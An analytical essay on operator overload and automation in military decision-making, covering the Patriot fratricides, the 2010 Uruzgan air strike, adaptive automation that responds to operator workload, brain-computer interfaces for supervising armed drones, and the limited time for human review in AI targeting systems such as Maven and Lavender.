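The Army's later changes dealt more directly with the operators. Hawley thinks the most important was accepting that the system can be wrong. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions before firing, put cases like the 2003 shootdowns into training and taught operators how to question a classification. But it did not make training much longer, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became experts. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script. That is a poor result for fourteen years of effort, although Hawley gives no error rates, so we can't tell whether the mistakes had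 become rarer.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agreed that they needed better ways to influence the automatic mode. But he warned against involving them in every decision, because a large missile attack could overwhelm them. He preferred to train crews on difficult cases until they learned when to trust the system and when to check it.

### From the missile battery to the command post

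Hawley and Swehla found related problems in the networked command posts they studied from 2013 to 2017. Their report does not discuss the shootdowns, but it describes commanders and staff who managed comfortably until the pace rose, and who most often complained of overload when events moved fast or took them by surprise. One company commander said, "Sometimes, I don't know what I'm missing."

These staffs had too much information, unlike the battery that shot down the Tornado, which had too little. The officer who coordinated an artillery battalion's command post counted 13 sources that he had to combine. If he spent 20 seconds on each, checking them all would take more than four minutes. He had no training for the role and did not know which sources were strong or weak, so he had to ask their operators when there was time. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot batteries to share more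 data with other systems. The artillery officer's experience suggests that a crew would also need help combining that data before the crucial minute begins.

Hawley and Swehla separate the load that comes with the job from the extra load that poor design, badly connected equipment and inexperience add. They argue that the largest source of extra load was people not knowing how to use the systems, alone or as a team. Most staff had taught themselves at the start of the exercise. More intuitive software would help staff with the controls but would not teach them how to command.

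Some commanders chose on their own to have a deputy watch the screens and pass on what mattered, which let them concentrate on commanding. Nobody had tested this rigorously, and Hawley and Swehla expected it to require more coordination. The arrangement also makes the commander dependent on what the deputy chooses to pass on.

The Army's usual tests were unlikely to find such problems, because each programme manager paid to assess his own system. Nobody had the job of testing the whole command post, where one officer had to use the output of all 13 systems.

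## The Uruzgan air strike of 2010

On 21 February 2010 two US Army helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, because a Special Forces captain believed they carried Taliban fighters. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian, including shopkeepers, students returning to university and people on their way to medical appointments. The Americans following the convoy had more than three hours to decide, compared with about a minute for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Some of the Americans doubted that the convoy was a threat.

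U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 people killed and 12 injured. The campaigner Swanson says survivors also counted 23 dead, while the US military counted 15 or 16. The Army made 23 compensation payments to the families of the dead, so in practice it accepted the higher number.

Two sets of records show how the mistake happened. One is the drone crew's transcript, which the Los Angeles Times obtained and released (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011, *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*). The other is the file of the Army investigation led by Major General Timothy McHale, which runs to more than 2,000 pages and covers many more people.

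### Who could see and hear what

At about three in the morning, a 12-man US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with Afghan police and soldiers. They planned to search the village for a bomb factory but had to wait for daylight. Meanwhile they intercepted radio messages that suggested the Taliban were gathering to attack. Just before five, the crew of a gunship overhead saw headlights five or six kilometres away. The captain in command on the ground couldn't see the vehicles, so he relied on a Predator drone to follow them.

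Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), an essay based on the Army's file, describes the channels that each group had.

| Group | Drone video | Text chat | Contact with the ground team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crew, Nevada | Yes | Yes | Radio |
| Video analysts, Florida | Yes | Yes | None |
| Special Forces command post, Kandahar | Yes | Yes | Satellite radio and phone |
| Ground team, Khod | No | No | – |

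The analysts' findings passed through three people before reaching the ground commander. HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an extract from a book on drone warfare, explains that analysts typed what they saw and sent it by chat to the drone crew's intelligence coordinator, who read it out. The pilot then chose what to relay by radio to an air controller on the ground, who told the commander. The drone crew did not know that the ground team had decided not to bring a portable video receiver, so they did not realise how much depended on the pilot's choice of words.

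The picture was also narrow, and a crew member compared it to looking through a "soda-straw". The camera stayed mostly on the leading pick-up truck, whose passengers were all men, while the women and children were in the two vehicles behind. Even a well-rested operator with nothing else to do could have missed some of them.

### How the reports of children changed

At 5.36 the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles. When the intelligence coordinator read this out, the camera operator swore and said he doubted children would be out at that hour. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the pilot complaining, "Why didn't he say possible child?" Two minutes later the analysts reported two children, and the pilot told the air controller about "two possible children".

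The pilot later said that he used "possible" when the crew were unsure of an analyst's report. That is reasonable, but he was less careful about weapons. When the analysts reported a "possible weapon", he relayed it as a "possible rifle". At 5.41, after what looked to the crew like a scuffle, he also reported the possible use of human shields without consulting the analysts, who had just reported a man helping a child into a vehicle.

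The subject came up again after 7.30, while the convoy was stopped for repairs. The pilot gave the air controller a count of 21 military-age males, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about 12, again without asking the analysts, and the pilot told the controller, "We're thinking early teens" (Elliott, 2011, *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan*). The analysts then revised their count to one adolescent, so the drone crew were not responsible for every change. The air controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

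The helicopter crews did not hear even this version. Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), which reprints another passage about the strike, says they learned of at least three weapons and 21 military-age males, but not of any adolescents or children.

### Three hours of missed chances

Soon after 6.49, two fast jets flew over and the convoy turned west instead of continuing south towards Khod. At 7.10 the lead analyst wrote that the convoy seemed to be leaving the area. She then added that it was too far from US forces to be moving round to attack them from the side. The intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell, and nobody passed her view to the air controller.

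A few minutes earlier, the pilot had told the controller that he couldn't tell whether the convoy was flanking or leaving. He later said that continuing to treat the convoy as a possible threat was the "conservative" choice because it protected the troops. An Air Force review found that he had acted responsibly by reporting the convoy's position and leaving the ground commander to interpret it. But the commander didn't know that the lead analyst had already rejected the flanking theory.

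Staff at the command post in Kandahar could have told him. The night duty officer had been in the job for three weeks, and the three officers senior to him were asleep. He made no log entries for two hours. After the day shift took over at 7.35, the new duty officer fetched the unit's lawyer, who advised that there were insufficient grounds for a strike. The convoy was moving away, it probably carried a child, and nobody had seen heavy weapons. The officers agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

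They did not tell the ground commander. To reach him by satellite phone, they would have had to send a chat message to the drone crew, who would radio the air controller, who would ask the commander to switch the phone on. The commander said he had told Kandahar between 8.20 and 8.30 that he was about to approve an attack. The investigators could not check this because the available log of his reports ended earlier.

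The helicopter crews received clearance to fire at 8.43. The convoy was then about 15 kilometres from Khod, nearly three times as far as when the gunship's crew first saw it. The ground commander thought it could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while a helicopter pilot estimated about three hours. The helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which indicated women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

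### Did too much information cause the error?

Eleven months later, *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reported that Air Force and Army officials considered information overload an underlying cause. The drone crew had been watching video while taking part in dozens of text and radio exchanges, and had not focused enough on the reports of children. An unnamed senior officer briefed on the inquiry said the deaths would have been prevented "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately."

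Shanker and Richtel report that the intelligence gathered by drones and other surveillance technologies had grown by 1,600% since the September 2001 attacks. They describe an analyst in Virginia who monitored ten screens and as many as 30 chats while talking to a pilot. His workload makes it plausible that overload was a problem for the Air Force, but it does not establish how busy the crew in Nevada were that morning.

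The chat and the video competed for the crew's attention, but the transcript also contains long conversations about whether one vehicle was a Chevrolet, a Jeep or a Ford. The crew returned to the subject several times over several hours, which suggests they were not constantly overloaded. Even 100 text and radio exchanges over three and a half hours would average about one every two minutes. Messages come in bursts, though, so the crew may still have had too much to do at particular moments.

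Nobody appears to have measured their workload, and the available evidence is incomplete. The military has not released the full chat log or the drone video, and the file contains no testimony from the camera operator.

The case for overload is stronger for the ground commander. McHale found him "overly tasked" because the command posts gave him so little help. He was directing a search in which his teams detained 70 men, following intercepted messages and taking reports from checkpoints, while judging a convoy he couldn't see and knew too little about. The night duty officer in Kandahar was underloaded instead. He usually monitored eight to ten operations, but this was the main one that night, and McHale described what he did as "a pretty passive kind of watching".

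### Eagerness, pressure and loose words

McHale put more weight on the drone crew's "desire to go kinetic", meaning to use lethal force. One of his investigators counted 19 passages in which the crew seemed inclined to confirm a target, and 13 in which they altered the analysts' assessments to fit. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the camera operator took this as proof that they were Taliban, saying "that's what they do" (Mother Jones, 2011). The lead analyst also found the prayers suspicious, because she had been taught in training that fighters prayed before an attack.

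The search for weapons shows the same tendency. The pilot told investigators that the crew had seen long cylindrical objects about 200 times. He then put the number of weapons at about 30, and later conceded that the analysts had made only one or two definite identifications. In his report, McHale counted three in three and a half hours. Rifles are common in Afghanistan, so three among a large group of men were weak evidence of an attack.

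The drone squadron's commander defended his crew by saying that they had expressed their eagerness only among themselves, and that the air controller was already pressing for a strike. The first defence is weak, because the pilot expressed his doubts about the children over the radio. The second has more support. The controller called the vehicles "bad" before the drone crew had looked at them, and by 5.12 he was saying that they needed to be destroyed along with everyone connected to them. The gunship's commander, who was running out of fuel, also indicated that he was ready to fire.

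The ground team had reasons to be afraid. Taliban fighters had ambushed them on an earlier mission, and the intercepted messages suggested they were about to be surrounded. As their fear grew, they began to see ordinary events as preparations for battle. When women and children left nearby villages, the commander took it as a sign of an imminent attack.

Some military terms made these fears sound like findings. "Military-age male" describes someone's age and sex, but McHale found that it implied all adult men were combatants. The air controller thought it could apply to a boy of 13. Calling movement "tactical" mattered because the rules on using force treated manoeuvring for advantage as grounds for a pre-emptive strike. Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, goes further, arguing that people cited weapons, "military aged males" and "flanking" to justify a strike they already wanted.

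The request for helicopters changed in a similar way. The ground commander asked for them as a precaution, but the crews received an emergency call for troops already in contact with the enemy. They arrived expecting to rescue a team that was about to be overrun.

Confused command contributed mainly because objections did not reach the ground commander. At 8.20 a colonel at Bagram, the next headquarters up, telephoned Kandahar to urge a strike. He believed the convoy was approaching Khod, although an icon on the video showed it heading southwest. The call took up the Kandahar commander's attention shortly before the attack, but there is no evidence that it influenced the ground commander, who did not know about it.

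### Missing a warning or discounting it

An overloaded operator may not take in a warning at all. A message about a child, for example, might scroll past while she is watching the road. A biased operator takes the warning in but gives it too little weight. One way to tell the difference is to look at what the operator does next. The drone crew noticed the warnings but discounted them. They read out the reports of children, disputed them and changed their wording, and they answered the analyst who said the convoy was leaving.

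Overload might still have contributed, because reconsidering a first impression takes effort, but some of the errors can be explained without it. The colonel at Bagram didn't wait for a briefing and missed the direction icon soon after walking into his operations centre. People in Kandahar understood and accepted the lawyer's advice, but it never reached the person who needed it.

Fewer chat windows or an alert for the word "child" might have helped if the crew had missed the messages, but an alert would have done little for a message they had already read aloud. Although the Florida unit doubled the staff in every position that night, its analysts still had to communicate with the ground through the drone crew. A direct radio link would have been more useful, as would a rule requiring the pilot to pass on analysts' words unchanged and state any disagreement separately.

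Delay alone would not have been enough either. The ground commander had already waited for hours, and McHale concluded that "the time bought by that patience was wasted". Waiting longer might have saved the convoy, but only if staff in Kandahar had used the time to tell the commander about the plan to stop and search the vehicles.

It also affects who is to blame. If the crew had more messages than anyone could follow, the people who designed their jobs would bear much of the responsibility. The crew bear more of it if they understood a warning and weakened it, though their training and the pressure from the ground still matter. The Los Angeles Times later said in *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* that the pilot and the Army captain on the ground had disregarded the analysts' warnings. That is harsher on the captain than the record supports, because he received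 only some of the warnings, and in a weaker form. Whether anyone breached the legal duty to take precautions in attack is a separate question.

### Reprimands and new rules

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. The Los Angeles Times noted that a reprimand usually ends an officer's career. McHale could not recommend discipline for the Air Force drone crew because his was an Army investigation, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate them. In its initial response, the U.S. Air Force (2010) listed problems with communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making, but did not list the amount of data.

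McChrystal ordered harder training scenarios, standard terminology and a mobile team to train command posts. Units also had to retrain in reporting civilian casualties, because the two command posts had taken 12 hours to report the likely deaths. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* says the special operations headquarters at first refused to report the deaths, despite drone video of women and children at the scene. In mid-March McChrystal also brought most special operations troops under his direct control, although it was unclear whether the strike had prompted this.

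He accepted McHale's recommendation to stop using "military-age male", but a journalist found the term still in use in 2013. Later Army guidance warned that words such as "flanking" could lead to unfounded assumptions about hostile intent. None of the measures announced in May 2010 limited how many channels a drone crew had to follow.

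## Systems that sense an operator's load and adapt

Adaptive automation, which the UK Ministry of Defence called for in 2018, is one way to limit how many channels a drone crew must follow. Engineers usually design it as a closed loop. The system estimates the operator's load, changes the operator's work if the load is too high or too low, and then estimates the load again. A thermostat controls a heater in much the same way, but an operator's load is far harder to measure than a room's temperature.

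### How the loop works

In a US Army laboratory report, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, divide the loop into monitoring, estimation and adaptation. At the desk with four video screens, it could run like this:

1. Sensors record the operator's heartbeat, pupils or brain activity, while software counts unanswered messages and vehicles on the screens.
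2. A classifier turns the last minute or so of readings into an estimate of her load.
3. A rule compares the estimate with two thresholds, one for overload and one for underload.
4. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system hides routine messages, takes over a feed or hands one back.

The change alters her load, the sensors record the difference, and the loop begins again.

An adaptive system can make the operator's job easier by hiding messages, or remove part of the job by taking over a feed. If it hides the wrong message, the operator may never learn that the message existed. During one raid, a commander missed radio calls about a change of plan until a colleague grabbed him. A rule that holds back messages from busy people would need an exception for such calls, and somebody would have to define that exception in advance.

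A gentler option is to present the same information differently. *AdaptiveCoPilot* estimates a pilot's load from blood flow in the brain and changes the visual, spoken and written cues it gives. Three expert pilots helped work out the rules for when it should switch between senses and how much information it should give. The rules are designed for preflight tasks, when a badly timed cue is less dangerous than in combat.

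### Does the timing of help matter?

Almost any help makes a hard task easier, so to justify the sensors, an experiment has to show that help triggered by an operator's physiological signals works better than help given at other times. Wilson and Russell (2007) made this comparison in a simulated drone task and reported that help triggered by these signals improved performance.

Another laboratory experiment used a stricter comparison. People had to keep a moving marker on target, and for one group the task switched between manual and automatic control according to their EEG. Each person in a second group got the same sequence of switches as someone in the first, so the amount of automation was equal but did not depend on their own brain activity. A third group got a random sequence. Switching by EEG improved performance and lowered reported workload, which suggests that the timing itself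 helped, although tracking a marker is much simpler than assessing a convoy.

Systems may be able to adapt to an operator's load without body sensors. In an experiment on supervising several uncrewed vehicles, automation turned on when an operator's accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold. Operators noticed more changes, understood the situation better and reported less workload than they did without automation. Permanent automation also helped, but adaptive automation helped operators notice more changes and reduced their reported workload further. However, a system triggered by mistakes turns on only after the operator has made some, which may be acceptable for missed changes on a map but not for wrongly approved strikes.

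### Asking the pilot or acting alone

Vogl and colleagues tested what happens at the moment of handover. They don't think it is feasible yet to turn raw body signals into reliable decisions, so they used a task model instead of sensors. The model assigned a load score to each of 192 combinations of tasks. It could project the load five seconds ahead because the researchers had scripted the scenario, whereas a real mission would be unscripted.

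Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flying hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a circle on a target and managing fuel. In half the sessions, the system suggested a handover by changing the colour of a switch, and the pilot decided. In the other half, it took over tasks and returned them without the pilot's approval. The researchers also varied whether the pilots had a panel showing the estimated load and the thresholds. The automation performed only slightly better than a novice, so handing over everything was not worthwhile.

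| Handover | Explanation panel | Understanding of the situation (0–1) | Predicting what comes next (0–1) | Radio score | NASA-TLX | Load in the task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot decides | No | 0.85 | 0.36 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 24.7 |
| Pilot decides | Yes | 0.82 | 0.54 | 76.7 | 59.9 | 26.0 |
| System acts alone | No | 0.70 | 0.21 | 47.7 | 61.1 | 22.9 |
| System acts alone | Yes | 0.57 | 0.72 | 40.8 | 62.2 | 22.5 |

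Pilots understood the situation better and did better on the radio when they decided on each handover themselves. The average load in the task model was slightly lower when the system acted alone, so a buyer who checked only that number would have chosen the version that left pilots less aware of the situation. However, the questions on understanding included which tasks the system had recently automated, and pilots remember that more easily when they pressed the switch themselves.

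Vogl and colleagues recommend asking the pilot and leaving out the panel by default. The averages support asking the pilot better than they support leaving out the panel. Pilots' own workload ratings barely differed between the four versions, and pilots predicted events better with the panel. Yet Vogl and colleagues write in their summary that the panel raised workload and that pilots predicted events better without it.

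Asking also adds work for an overloaded pilot, who must read a suggestion and decide. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that a forced handover can be a vital safety net if the pilot is incapacitated. A sensible rule might be for the system to act without asking only when the pilot can't answer.

### Progress towards real cockpits

Reports about Tempest, the fighter that the UK is developing with Italy and Japan, describe a less careful rule. Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, cites a 2022 BBC report that sensors in the pilot's helmet would monitor brain signals. AI could take over if the signals showed that the pilot was unconscious or overwhelmed by stress. Unlike an unconscious pilot, a stressed one might be interrupted while deciding whether to fire. The BBC report described a planned feature and is not evidence that it works.

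Thales, a defence electronics company, makes broader claims in a white paper. It says that well-designed AI can reduce operators' cognitive burden and that its own products already use human-machine teaming, but the paper contains no trial data. Although Thales sells such products, it also warns that the same technology may increase complacency, over-reliance and skill fade.

Researchers in NATO countries are still working on the first steps of the loop. In July 2026, a joint study by Germany's aerospace centre and its air force was comparing measures of pilots' workload (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026, *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*). In *Windows into the mind*, Hamann and Carstengerdes (2026) say only that adaptive assistance "might be possible" with new technology.

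Differences between the laboratory and the aircraft help explain this caution. *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (2025) describes a trial in which people wore a wet EEG cap, a heart monitor and eye-tracking glasses. They did easy, medium and hard tasks on the ground, then repeated them in level flight and in a sustained spiral at 2G, which doubles a person's apparent weight. Repeating the tasks is a good way to separate their effect on the signals from the effect of flying.

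*Trusted human-autonomy teaming in teleoperations*, a project at the University of New South Wales in Australia planned for 2017 to 2020, aimed to build a system that senses the load on people operating vehicles remotely and adapts to it. Its sensors would include EEG, heart monitors and speech analysis, and its software would divide the work between people and machines. The plan depended on four hypotheses, each building on the one before: suitable indicators would guide the division of work, this would balance the load, balanced load would improve missions, and better missions would increase commanders' trust. The project's presentation reports a simulation facility and delays in recruiting volunteers, but no test of the hypotheses. The third needs the most scrutiny, because in the US Army trial pilots' understanding was worse with the version that had the lower modelled load.

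### Training that adjusts to load

A closed loop is safer in training, because a wrong estimate only makes an exercise too easy or too hard. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this approach with 15 Royal Netherlands Air Force pilots, half of whom had 35 flying hours or fewer.

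The pilots wore EEG caps and virtual reality headsets and flew two-minute exercises at five levels of difficulty, from clear weather to heavy fog with a false horizon. After each exercise, a classifier labelled the pilot's workload high or low. The next exercise was one level easier after a "high" and one level harder after a "low". Each pilot also flew a second set in which the difficulty simply rose from level 1 to level 5.

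The adaptive version made no significant difference to workload, engagement, simulator sickness or flying accuracy. None of the pilots noticed that the exercises were responding to them. Ten preferred the adaptive version once the researchers had explained it, but this is weak support for adaptation. One of them liked not knowing what would come next, which a random order would also have given him.

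The classifier is a likely reason for this result. For five of the 15 pilots it produced the same label every time, whatever the difficulty. A pilot whom it always labelled "low" would start at level 3, move to levels 4 and 5, and stay there even if he was struggling. Van Weelden and colleagues had trained it on six other pilots, whose load they had raised with a listening and memory exercise. They think it may have learned to detect listening, or doing two things at once, whereas the difficulty now came from fog. With so few pilots and such an unreliable estimate of load, the result is weak evidence about whether good adaptive training would work.

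*Cognitive Load-Based Curriculum Adaption in Human-Machine Teaming Training Scenarios* (McConville, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate method. In its example, the trainee steers a surface vessel to round up underwater drones. The difficulty depends on four factors, each set from 0 to 4: the number of drones, how spread out they are, the number of obstacles and the size of the obstacles. This gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, from which software chooses a sequence of 20 exercises that runs from all zeros to all fours.

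After each exercise, the system combines heart-rate variability, skin conductance and the trainee's NASA-TLX answers into a single load score. Based on this score and her performance, it moves her forward, repeats the exercise or moves her back. Using both load and performance improves on the Dutch rule, because a trainee who has given up may show as little load as one who finds the task easy. A single load score can still hide disagreement between the measures. If her questionnaire gives 80 and the sensors give 20, the average of 50 suggests a comfortable load but may not match anything she experienced.

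Some of the team work for CAE, which makes training simulators. The team describes the method's design and expects it to help people learn efficiently, but reports no results from trainees.

### How the loop fails

If the classifier mistakes overload for underload, the system gives more work to an operator who already has too much. A false alarm takes work away from someone who was coping. For example, an analyst's heart might race because she has noticed a child near a target. If the system classified this as overload and took over the feed, it would remove her from a decision she was right to find difficult.

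The help may also come too late. If the classifier reports overload only when more than half of the last 60 seconds show signs of it, it needs at least 30 seconds to react to a sudden crisis. If the operator then takes 10 seconds to read and accept the suggestion, at least 40 seconds have passed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute in all.

Another failure is oscillation, in which the system keeps taking a task and giving it back. Suppose each of the four feeds needs 15 seconds of attention a minute, so the operator's utilisation is 1. The system takes a feed when utilisation is above 0.9 and returns it when utilisation is below 0.8. Taking one feed lowers her utilisation to 0.75, so the system returns it. Utilisation then rises to 1 again, and the cycle could continue indefinitely even though nothing on the screens has changed.

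A designer can stop it by lowering the second threshold to 0.6. Her utilisation then stays at 0.75, between the two thresholds, until the work itself gets easier. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the load of the task that moves, which here is 0.25. The Dutch training system had no gap, since its classifier could only output "high" or "low". It would still have moved a pilot at exactly the right level up or down, unless he was already at the top or bottom. Van Weelden and colleagues suggest adding a middle category.

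These remedies have drawbacks. Averaging over a longer period reduces false alarms and oscillation, but it delays help in a crisis. A wider gap between thresholds keeps the system stable, but it keeps the operator away from the feed for longer, so she has more to catch up on when it returns.

Silent handovers cause a different kind of error. If the software takes a feed without the operator noticing, she may waste time watching it. If it returns a feed unnoticed, nobody is watching it, which is more dangerous. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown made a similar mistake when he gave an order without realising that the batteries were still in automatic mode. Displaying the change may not be enough, since understanding in the US Army trial was lowest when pilots had an explanation but no say. Asking the operator to confirm each return would prevent feeds from going unwatched, but it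 would also give her one more thing to do.

### A helmet that did not work for everyone

A worked example for British teams that assess military AI shows that these problems go beyond engineering. In it, a helmet's internal sensors link the wearer to an AI system so that one person can coordinate several military assets. The team in the example starts with the Ministry of Defence's ethical risk toolkit, part of JSP 936, which treats such a helmet as a closed-loop adaptive system.

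The team found that the helmet is unlikely to fall under the medicines regulator's authority, because it is non-invasive and meant to improve performance. The team also concludes that privacy concerns are limited, because no outside party can see the data and only anonymised records are kept for training and audits. In a small unit, however, the date and the mission could be enough to identify the wearer. Anonymity could also hinder an investigation into a mistaken strike, since investigators would want to know what the helmet recorded about the operator involved.

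The team identifies sensory and cognitive overload as a harm. It also connects overload to control, because how the helmet presents information affects how the wearer responds. The team uses expert advice and tests to find a workable combination of visual, neural and touch signals, and it prepares training for operators. The case includes no measure of load and no limit on it, so another team could not check whether the chosen combination was good enough.

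The sensors do not work on people who have both freckles and red hair, a problem nobody had looked for. The testers noticed this early and stopped including such people, so they were largely missing from the data. Because the law does not specifically protect people with this combination, nobody raised their exclusion as discrimination. No alternative materials are available. The armed forces decide they need the helmet urgently enough to adopt it anyway, and take steps to protect the careers of those who can't use it.

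A helmet sensor that works badly for some people could be worse than one that doesn't work for them at all. Excluding people from a job because the sensor fails on them is unfair, but at least the failure is known. If the sensor picks up a weak signal from some wearers, the system may classify them as calm and give them more to do. Testers would find this only by comparing the helmet's estimates with other measures of load for many kinds of people, including those they had been inclined to leave out.

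For the longer term, the case calls for assessments at fixed points to check that operators are managing their load safely. Medical and training staff would use the results to improve support. The assessments could reveal gradual strain, or a software update that has made the job harder. They are unlikely to catch an overload that lasts three minutes, so the team would also need records from the missions.

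### Connecting the brain to the machine

A brain-computer interface goes further than a sensing helmet. It converts brain signals into commands and can also send information to the brain. Surgeons can implant the device, or a person can wear it on the scalp, where the skull weakens the signals. Enemark considers whether fighter pilots should use such devices to supervise "loyal wingmen", armed drones with AI that fly alongside a crewed jet. The US Air Force envisages up to five of these drones for each jet.

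The moral case for the idea is that a faster pilot could prevent more unjust deaths. If a drone's AI mistook an airliner for an enemy aircraft and began an attack, the pilot would have to notice and stop it. Brain signals are typically faster than hand movements, so an interface that reads them could let her intervene sooner. Enemark notes that some writers go further. For example, a 2020 RAND study predicted that such interfaces might become the only way for people to keep pace with machines and stay involved in decisions.

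How much time this would save depends on which step is slow. If the pilot needs eight seconds to work out that the aircraft is an airliner and half a second to press a button, sending the command from her brain would save half a second at most. A larger saving would require getting information into her brain faster, without her having to read it from a screen.

That feature also worries Enemark most. He argues that a pilot who receives the AI's output directly in her brain could come to feel at one with it. She might then see no sense in overriding the AI, because its conclusion would no longer feel like somebody else's. She would be formally in charge but would exercise no independent judgement. On this view, the interface would worsen automation bias instead of correcting it, and the risk applies to devices on the scalp as well as implants.

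Nobody has yet shown that this happens, and Enemark presents it as a possibility. An interface that only sent commands would largely avoid it but would offer a smaller gain in speed. His argument is therefore strongest against the devices that would increase speed the most.

His other objection applies to implants. The law protects captured pilots because they can no longer fight. If a pilot has an implant that the enemy cannot jam, she might still be able to summon an armed drone from her cell. Her captors could regard her as a continuing threat and kill her, or force her to have surgery to remove the implant. They might treat other prisoners the same way on suspicion alone. An implant that switched itself off when the pilot ejected would reduce the danger to her captors, but it would protect her only if they believed it was off.

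Enemark concludes that these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of faster intervention. He also considers slowing the AI down to a speed that people can follow, much as Bainbridge advised for process plants, but thinks armed forces may resist this because they want to act faster than their enemies. He recommends continuing to require that a pilot can control the drones meaningfully without any such enhancement, so a pilot who can't do that with five drones would have to fly with fewer.

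## AI-assisted targeting and the time left for review

Several armed forces now use AI to find targets much faster than their staff could by hand. The software is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends options but leaves the formal decision to a person. Officials often publish figures for how fast it works and how many targets it produces, but seldom for how long someone spends checking each target.

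### ASGARD and the digital targeting web

Project ASGARD is the British Army's network for finding and striking targets. Its information can come from drones, radar or soldiers' sightings. Army representatives told the defence publisher Janes in July 2025 that AI then identifies and prioritises targets and suggests weapons to destroy them. People still decide whether to strike, and the UK Ministry of Defence describes ASGARD as providing "decision-support". According to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, the ministry's policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That phrase sets no minimum time for a decision.

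The Army's claims about speed have grown quickly. In 2025 a senior officer told Janes that a process that might once have taken hours or days now took seconds or minutes. In June 2026 General Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said that the planning time for a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, had fallen from 72 hours to one. He joked that he didn't know what the staff would do with the other 71 hours. Digi24's *Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului nostru* reports that he also expected a corps to hit up to ten times as many targets a day, limited only by its ammunition.

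The reported uses so far have been in exercises. In one, a headquarters in a London Underground station handled about 10 terabytes of data a day, according to UNIAN's *Танк против лошади*. In another, in Kenya, two ground robots scouted ahead and sent what they found straight into the network (Szondy, 2026, *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*). The tenfold increase in speed in that headline is the manufacturer's own claim (West, 2026, *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network*).

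In 2025 the ministry called for a digital targeting web to cover all the services, and ASGARD is the Army's part of it. The government promised a basic version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a think-tank study from November 2026, finds strong foundations but some gaps, including a shortage of digital skills, and recommends testing the web at realistic scale. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* points to a "dearth of outcome metrics". Without such metrics, the ministry can show that decisions have become faster but cannot show whether their quality has fallen.

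### Maven Smart System

The US equivalent is further along. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software built mainly by Palantir that puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. AI models find possible targets in the images and draw a yellow box around each. The user checks the label, selects a target and compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could reach it. An algorithm can rank these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

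The best-known claim about staff numbers is that, in exercises the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An exercise cannot show how many of the targets would have turned out to be civilians. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

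CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, ten times what was possible before. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote that people would always make the final decision, but that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). The journalist Katrina Manson says every US combatant command was using Maven by then (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*).

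### Gospel and Lavender

Accounts of the Israeli systems contradict each other. Most of the detail comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazines +972 and Local Call. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) presents their claims alongside the military's public explanation of June 2024.

| System | The Israeli military's account | The unnamed officers' account |
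|---|---|---|
| Gospel (Habsora) | Combines intelligence and points analysts to objects that may be linked to armed groups | Helped create a "mass assassination factory" |
| Lavender | A database for organising and comparing intelligence; a listing alone does not make someone a lawful target | Identified up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, with about one in ten identifications wrong |
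| Human review | Analysts investigate each Gospel suggestion independently, and an authorised officer approves it | One officer spent about 20 seconds on each proposed Lavender target |

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the number of targets produced had risen from 50 a year to 100 in one day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza. These were proposed targets, not strikes.

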